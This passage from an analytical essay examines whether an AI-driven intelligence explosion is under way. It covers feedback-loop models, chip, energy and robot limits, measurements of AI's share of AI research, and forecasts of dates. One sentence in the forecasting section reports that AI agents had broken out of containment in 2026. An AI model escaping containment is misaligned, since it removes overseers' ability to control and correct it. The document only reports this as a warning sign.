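A software explosion might run out of easy improvements after a year but leave behind a very large AI workforce, which could then work on chips. 80,000 Hours finds that people with a background in mathematics or computer science tend to expect this sequence, with an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. Economists tend to expect the chip and robot loops to matter most, and the whole process to take 5 to 20 years.

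### Loops that are too weak alone

A loop that would fade by itself can still sustain an acceleration if it feeds another loop that feeds it back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues work out when this happens in an economy with several research sectors. Take two sectors, software and hardware, with invented numbers:

| | If software improves by 1% | If hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress rises by | 0.7% | 0.4% |
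| Speed of hardware progress rises by | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If software doubles while hardware stays the same, the speed of software progress rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62. That speed would have to double to keep the percentage growth rate constant, so the growth rate falls by 19 percent. Hardware's growth rate would also fall if only hardware doubled. But if both double, the speed of progress in each rises by a factor of 2^(0.7 + 0.4), or 2.14, and both growth rates rise by 7 percent.

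The four numbers form a feedback matrix, and 1.1 is its largest eigenvalue. There is a mix of improvements that raises every sector's speed by the same multiple of that sector's own improvement, and the eigenvalue is this multiple. (Here the mix is equal parts software and hardware.) Progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1. For two sectors, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it is:

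½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

The eigenvalue depends on the cross-effects b and c only through their product, so they raise it only if chips and software each speed up progress in the other. If better chips sped up software research but better software didn't help improve chips, c would be 0 and the eigenvalue would drop to 0.7.

AI progress also feeds back through spending, because more capable AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more computation. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration then requires the strengths of three loops to add up to more than 1. These are the software loop, whose strength in the simplest case is r, and two spending loops, one through training and data and the other through computation for research. An r of 0.7 is too low by itself, but it would be enough if the spending loops contributed 0.2 each.

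In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, which is a large assumption. The model convincingly shows that an r below 1 doesn't rule out acceleration. I put much less weight on the six-year figure. Cunningham and colleagues list five more quantities that researchers would have to measure before applying the test with spending loops, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

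### Paying for the chips

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to run and can do the work of an office worker. 80,000 Hours suggests that it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, so investors would spend trillions of dollars on chip production. An early form of this loop, in which revenue from chips funds more chips, already exists. By the organization's figures, the leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. At the midpoints of these ranges, revenue doubled about 1.2 times for each doubling of computing power. Better algorithms and new uses also raised revenue, so the added computing power explains only part of the growth.

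Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy for long. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of power, capital or economic growth may slow the growth of computation. If AI investment started at 2 percent of world output and doubled every year while output grew by 3 percent a year, it would pass 10 percent of output in about two and a half years and equal all of it in about six. After that, computation could keep growing at the same pace only if chips got cheaper much faster or AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

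Investors might also lose patience sooner. In *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, Krugman recalls the telecom companies that advertised films on demand in any hotel room in 1999. Nearly everything they promised came true, but revenue came too slowly to prevent a collapse in investment and then a recession. A similar bust would delay the chip loop, perhaps by years.

Electricity could run short even if there were enough money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year. If chips continue to double in energy efficiency every 2.7 years, AI's electricity use would grow about 2.6-fold a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill thought AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold from its early 2025 level, which would take about five years at that rate. From around 2030, the chip stock could keep growing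 at its present rate only if power generation grew nearly as fast or chip efficiency improved much faster.

### Factories that build factories

Doubling the number of factories today would not double output, because there would be nobody to staff the new ones. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit, since factories can make robots. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that automating production would speed up growth dramatically even if people still did all the research.

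*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, which gives him a full list of what the economy needs to make a copy of itself. He then uses a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which this economy can expand.

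With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

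An automated economy would grow faster than today's mainly because it could put nearly all its output into expansion. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

An economy would need years to reach that pace, because it has to start with its existing machines. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Other models give slower growth even after the transition. 80,000 Hours cites work by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise growth to 30 percent a year, enough to double the economy every 2.6 years.

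The robot industry is far from either rate. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately. The current supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some thirty times present output. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, if converted, might produce 100 million to a billion robots a year. Reducer production would have to grow at least 200-fold to support that output.

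Binder answers the objection that machines may never learn some jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument assumes that most people can do the remaining tasks, so it is weak if those tasks need rare skills. A twentyfold rise is also only a little over four doublings, though Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by the time production has grown that much.

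Introducing a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion to be possible but says very little about how likely it is. I think Grilo is right, because the tables give a growth rate for an economy in which machines can do every job that production requires, but no evidence on whether or when machines will be able to. Governments could also forbid such machines, though Binder doubts that every government would, because a country that allowed them would be vastly richer within a few years.

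Some writers expect doubling times to fall far below a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots could pay for their own replacement so quickly that their number might double in months. They also note that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours, and that one bacterium divides in less than ten minutes. These rates evolved without a planner who could make large investments now for faster growth later. But no plant makes steel or computer chips, and the long supply chains behind those products would slow an industrial economy's growth.

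### Energy and waste heat

The time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it limits how fast it can grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder describes a hypothetical solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day. It produces the energy used to make it in ten days, so a power supply made of such panels can grow by at most a tenth of its size per day, which means doubling every seven days. Real solar power takes about 1.6 years, counting everything that goes into it, and switching from fossil fuels to solar cuts Binder's maximum growth rate for the whole economy by more than half.

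Binder then designs a solar power system that can be copied quickly. It uses thin plastic film, which robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year, instead of glass panels that last 25 years. Its batteries are made mostly of iron ore. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Including factories and production delays, it could double every 16 days. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests rather than a year. The result covers only energy, and Binder says that robots and chips might be harder to multiply.

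Energy capture on Earth can double only a limited number of times. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 3,000-fold rise amounts to 11.6 doublings, which may be too many. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, so the rise would take it to 54,000, almost half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Binder calculates that his panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the Earth's land. That is 333 times current use, or 8.4 doublings.

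| Growth in energy use | Doubling time | Time to grow 333-fold | Time to grow 3,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 percent a year | 30 years | 255 years | 352 years |
| 30 percent a year | 2.6 years | 22 years | 31 years |
| 100 percent a year | 1 year | 8.4 years | 11.6 years |

Materials could run short earlier. Binder's solar cells contain iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings from now. He notes that seawater contains plenty of iodine and that designs without caesium should be possible.

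Nuclear power would avoid covering the continents with panels, but it would heat the planet. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses this as the "Kelvin Limit", a name from Nachtrieb and Smith's list of limits on AI data centre growth. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion add heat that would not otherwise be there. Solar power mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale desert does.

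Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so 1 percent more heat raises the Earth's temperature by about a quarter of a percent. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates like a body at 255 kelvin. If nuclear power supplied a hundred times today's energy, it would add 1,800 terawatts of heat, or 1.5 percent. The direct warming would be about 1 °C. The extra heat is close to what a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, and that doubling warms the planet by around 3 °C once clouds, ice and water vapour have responded. At 3,000 times today's energy, the direct warming alone would be 24 °C.

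Economists often reply to such limits that growth can come from making better things with the same resources. Abbot and Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* describes a long dispute between economists and natural scientists on this point. The argument applies less here because Binder's forecasts concern the physical quantity of goods rather than their value. Leaving the Earth would postpone the limit, but not for long at these rates. According to the physics blog Do the Math, energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would equal the sun's entire output within 1,400 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 44 years.

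### Where more intelligence helps little

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to speed up science enormously but not without limit. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* compares intelligence to air force pilots, who achieve little without planes. He proposes asking what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each kind of work. Those returns can be limited because cells and animals take time to grow, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and laws or public reluctance can delay a technology that works. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because a sufficiently intelligent researcher finds ways around many of these obstacles.

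A drug might take four years to design and eight to test. If AI made the design instant, the drug would arrive in eight years instead of twelve, only 1.5 times as fast. If AI also found a drug so effective that its trials took half as long, the drug would arrive in four years, three times as fast. Testing ten times as many drugs at once would not make any of them arrive sooner, but after the first wait, ten times as many would arrive each year if there were enough patients.

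The returns therefore differ by field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models how AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. The same AI could transform software design but make only a modest difference to cancer treatment.

Construction is the slow part of the loops that run through chips and energy. Robots could work through the night and build many sites at once, but foundations still have to set before the walls go up, and a chip factory needs its machines before it can make anything. A fixed minimum construction time rules out a finite-time singularity, whatever the largest eigenvalue is, as Ord showed for generation times, but it still allows a great deal of growth. If every factory took at least a year to build, the chip-production loop could complete at most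 ten cycles in a decade, and tripling the number of chips each cycle would multiply it by about 59,000.

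## How much AI now contributes to AI research

The software loop does not depend on building factories, and part of it is already running. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, while people still set the research priorities. Nobody has directly measured how much this speeds up the research. The evidence is limited to partial measures, mostly from the companies themselves.

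### Code, experiments and research decisions

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The count covers code that went into production, not scripts or experimental code, and it doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

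A broader measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 to 26 percent at Anthropic between March and August 2026. They take the figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies publish such numbers regularly. This growth is very fast, but AI's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work, because the first tasks to be automated are probably the most routine. If AI did that 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

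Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

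The human choice in these cases was known to be poor. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude is therefore getting better at catching mistakes, but the test gives little reason to think it could replace a good researcher's judgement.

Claude does much better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how slow the original code was, so these results are no reason to expect a 52-fold speed-up in real training.

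In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, a difficulty with small experiments described in the section on bottlenecks.

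OpenAI's figures show how much AI agents' success varies by task. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports that agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so if they delegate harder ones as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

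An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work in mid-August. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing supply had grown a great deal over the same period, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

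### Time horizons, a trial and two surveys

METR compares very different AI models by their time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on its tasks. One task, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took people about eight hours. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, while GPT-5's was about three hours.

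Anthropic cites time horizons of four minutes for its best model of March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for one released a year after that. The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what its tasks can measure. A model that fails half the time on tasks of that length needs supervision, which the measure doesn't account for. It also leaves out most of the work of deciding which tasks are worth doing.

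AI that does well on tests may not make people more productive. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers were allowed to use AI on some tasks but not others. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The models of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The programmers' mistaken impression is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

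That caution applies to two surveys from 2026. In one, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked technical workers how much AI had raised their productivity and got answers of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. In the other, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, and the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports to be weak evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging AI's effect on their productivity.

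METR's expenditure-horizon study, the NanoGPT test described earlier, does not rely on self-reports and found much smaller gains. But it tested agents working alone on one heavily optimized program, while the surveys cover people working with agents across all their work, so both results can be right.

### From more code to more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) suggests three reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. It also greatly speeds up work on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, which may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. Researchers may also produce some code simply because they enjoy working this way.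 In a 2025 study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how much these effects could matter. If AI code is twice as long as it needs to be, eight times as much code does four times as much work. If half of that work is low-stakes and worth a tenth of the normal value, total output is worth 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 times what it was before. If labour counts for a third of research effort and there is no extra computation for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.2^(1/3), or about 1.3.

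Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code, and it now has an automated reviewer read every change first. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Experts disagree widely about the last step, from faster labour to faster progress. The METR note's guess is that progress would double if researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the figure at around 5. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain. If progress rises with a fixed power of labour productivity, a genuine fourfold gain would make progress 2.2 times as fast on the first estimate,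 1.8 times on the second and 1.3 times on the third. Redwood Research doubts both the fourfold claim and Anthropic's reasoning that such a gain would speed up progress only a little.

### Is progress itself getting faster?

Measuring how much the models improve avoids the problem of valuing code. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale, on which a model's score rises by a few points with each doubling of effective compute. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and examined its models' scores on a version of this index. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the earlier estimate that the company made two years' progress in one.

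Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is imprecise, and other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free.

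*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation for the acceleration. The estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration is a guess that outsiders can't check, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, almost a year before the release of Claude Code. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. A doubling of the pace can therefore come from a new training method, so it isn't by itself a sign that AI is improving AI.

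Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

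The newest data, from December, are harder to interpret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which followed a similar release by OpenAI, records how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. This measure doesn't depend on how a company tunes its models for tests, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

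### The 15 percent threshold

Faster progress sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a test with three factors:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first factor, r, at 1, their estimate for the leading companies. The third is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the index when effective compute rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

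When r is 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or growth will slow. Doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points, so each 4.5-point gain must double research effort to keep growth from slowing. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive, or nearly 17 percent with compounding.

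Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by about 9 percent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and research effort doubled every eight points. The threshold is a doubling every 4.5 points, so the feedback was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. Productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold to reach the threshold.

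Almost every number in this calculation is weak. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and they were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The gain also refers to the output of people, who account for only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Their value for r assumes that efficiency triples every year, while the newer estimate mentioned earlier is tenfold. The table shows how the comparison changes.

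| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Productivity only doubled | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Tenfold efficiency growth, and labour is a third of effort | 7% | 3% |

Faster growth in efficiency is enough to reverse the result only if the fourfold gain applies to research as a whole. Other errors could raise the threshold. The growing use of agents may have put r below 1, as explained earlier. The figure of 6.5 also rests on the assumption that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra computation does, which may be untrue if many algorithms work well only at large scale.

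METR's November estimate provides a rough check on the 9 percent figure. If AI accounts for four-fifths of the acceleration, it made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a gain of about 3 percent per point. This understates the gain in research effort, because some effort goes into overcoming the rising difficulty of finding ideas, but it still suggests that 9 percent was too high.

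The average gain since February 2025 was therefore probably below the threshold, but the latest gains could still be above it. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because slightly improving a model that can hardly do research adds little. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

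At Anthropic, the share of work done under only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent, and at OpenAI, the share of research computation that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold. Both trends fit this view, but neither gives a figure per ECI point. Chan and colleagues also write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they rely on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so this isn't independent evidence. A trial that gave some research teams a newer model and others an older one would be much more informative.

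### Fast progress where answers can be checked

Even above the threshold, AI's abilities might accelerate only in certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities adds a second condition. AI research can accelerate as long as AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, but for broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must also keep raising them by enough.

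In their equations, this adds a term to the strength of the feedback. Suppose the strength is 1.2, which is enough for algorithms to improve at an accelerating rate. If each 1 percent rise in efficiency also makes further efficiency gains 0.3 percent less useful for broad capabilities, the strength for those capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate, but progress in broad capabilities would not. The data shortage described earlier could have this effect.

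Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest example of how fast AI can advance where answers can be checked. By April, AI had mostly helped with the easiest problems on the list Terence Tao described. By October, it had settled hundreds of major open problems and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These are different sets of problems, but the later results were much harder.

Proofs suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check every step and the work needs no laboratory or new measurements. The results show that AI can find ideas that experts had missed for decades, which is good evidence against the view that it can only do routine work. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do in fields where a failed attempt takes months.

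AI systems also fail at many tasks whose answers can be checked. OpenAI's system failed on most of the open problems it tried, and the company's agents fail at most complex inference coding tasks, even though computers can test the code.

AI research includes work that is easy to check and work that is not. Making a fixed program run faster is easy to check, like proving a theorem, and Claude's speed-up on this task rose from threefold to 52-fold in less than a year. Designing a new kind of model is harder to check, because a method that looks good in a small test may fail at full scale. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

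Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, with rapid gains in software, games and mathematics but slow progress in messier fields, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow acceleration might soon become broad. An AI optimizing only for higher test scores might discover, for example, how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. A system with those abilities could quickly improve at work that no computer can score.

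## Forecasts of the date

In his 1965 paper, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second and expected human-level AI around 2010, when he projected that machines would match it. Computers reached that speed roughly on time, but human-level AI did not follow. Vinge's forecast range, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. Since 2005, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so it is too early to judge his forecasts.

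Aaronson made the opposite mistake in *The Singularity Is Far*, where he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia". By 2022 he was less sure. He wrote in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that nobody knew whether engineers could build a superintelligence, but that people would know vastly more by the end of the decade.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, now says that the singularity "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He says that if he had seen the news of September 2026 twenty years earlier, it would have looked to him like the beginning of one. AI agents had broken out of containment and AI had solved a famous mathematical problem, which are the warning signs that sceptics in 2006 said they would wait for. This is good evidence that he was wrong about the pace of AI progress,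 but weaker evidence that this progress has begun to sustain itself.

### The doomsday equation

The most precise date came from outside AI. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an equation for the growth of world population:

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants. They reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should be better at overcoming natural hazards and should grow faster. If k is 1, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. This is the same hyperbolic growth that appears in some models of self-improving AI, and it reaches infinity at a date t₀:

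N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had a k of 0.99, a K of 179 billion and a t₀ of 2026.87 (Friday, 13 November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 percent on average.

| Year | Population by the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Doubling time by the equation |
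|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 years |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 26 years |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 19 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 14 years |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8 years |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.5 years |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 11 months |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. Stuart Umpleby's list of replies to the paper includes one from 1987 titled "Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell below the curve around 2000.

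*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the equation's failure to its neglect of finite resources. That explanation is doubtful, because food supply per person rose over the period. Growth slowed because women had fewer children, on average about five each in the 1960s and a little over two today. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s at slightly above 2 percent a year and is now below 1 percent, whereas the equation required 3.7 percent in 2000 and more than 50 percent in 2025.

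The margin of error was misleading because it measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the equation stayed true, and ignored possible changes in how people behave. The date was also less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with a k of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

Anyone could have known in 1960 that the curve had to fail before it reached infinity, because from about May 2025 it required the population to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This is Ord's argument about generation times applied to people. But this physical limit couldn't be used to predict when the forecast would fail, since births slowed decades before the length of pregnancy could have limited growth. TIME reported that von Foerster himself did not believe the population would become infinite.

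Hyperbolic growth need not stop soon. A forecast for 1990 made with the equation in 1960 would have been only about 6 percent too low. The growth ended when people with more resources stopped having more children, which broke the feedback loop. The corresponding link in AI is that companies with more revenue buy more chips, and so far they have continued to do so.

### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts range from next year to the next century, partly because they come from very different groups. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, and from superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with eight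 experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the 2025 scenario AI 2027, revises its forecasts every few months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest ones. The table also includes individual forecasts by Ord and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

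| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task, if science continues undisrupted | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | Someone announces the first general AI system | Median 2033 |
| METR, August 2025 | Effective compute grows as much in two years, before 2029, as it did from 2018 to 2024 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
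| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world and at least doubles the pace of science | Median 2038; 80% range from about 2029 to beyond 2126 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI can do AI research without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
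| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target, and companies often choose targets they may well miss.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard for general intelligence. A system on the market must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. Assuming the panel eventually agrees that such a system exists, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that this happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters put the median at 2047, three years earlier than the experts. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' probabilities fall to roughly 20 percent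 by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

METR asked about the pace of progress rather than a level of ability. Six years' growth in two years would triple the pace, and the two-year period has to start by January 2027 to end in time. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The pace surprised the AI Futures Project, whose members now infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that happening by November.

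In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. However, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) mentions a guest post he published in September in which Naam argued that no explosion is imminent.

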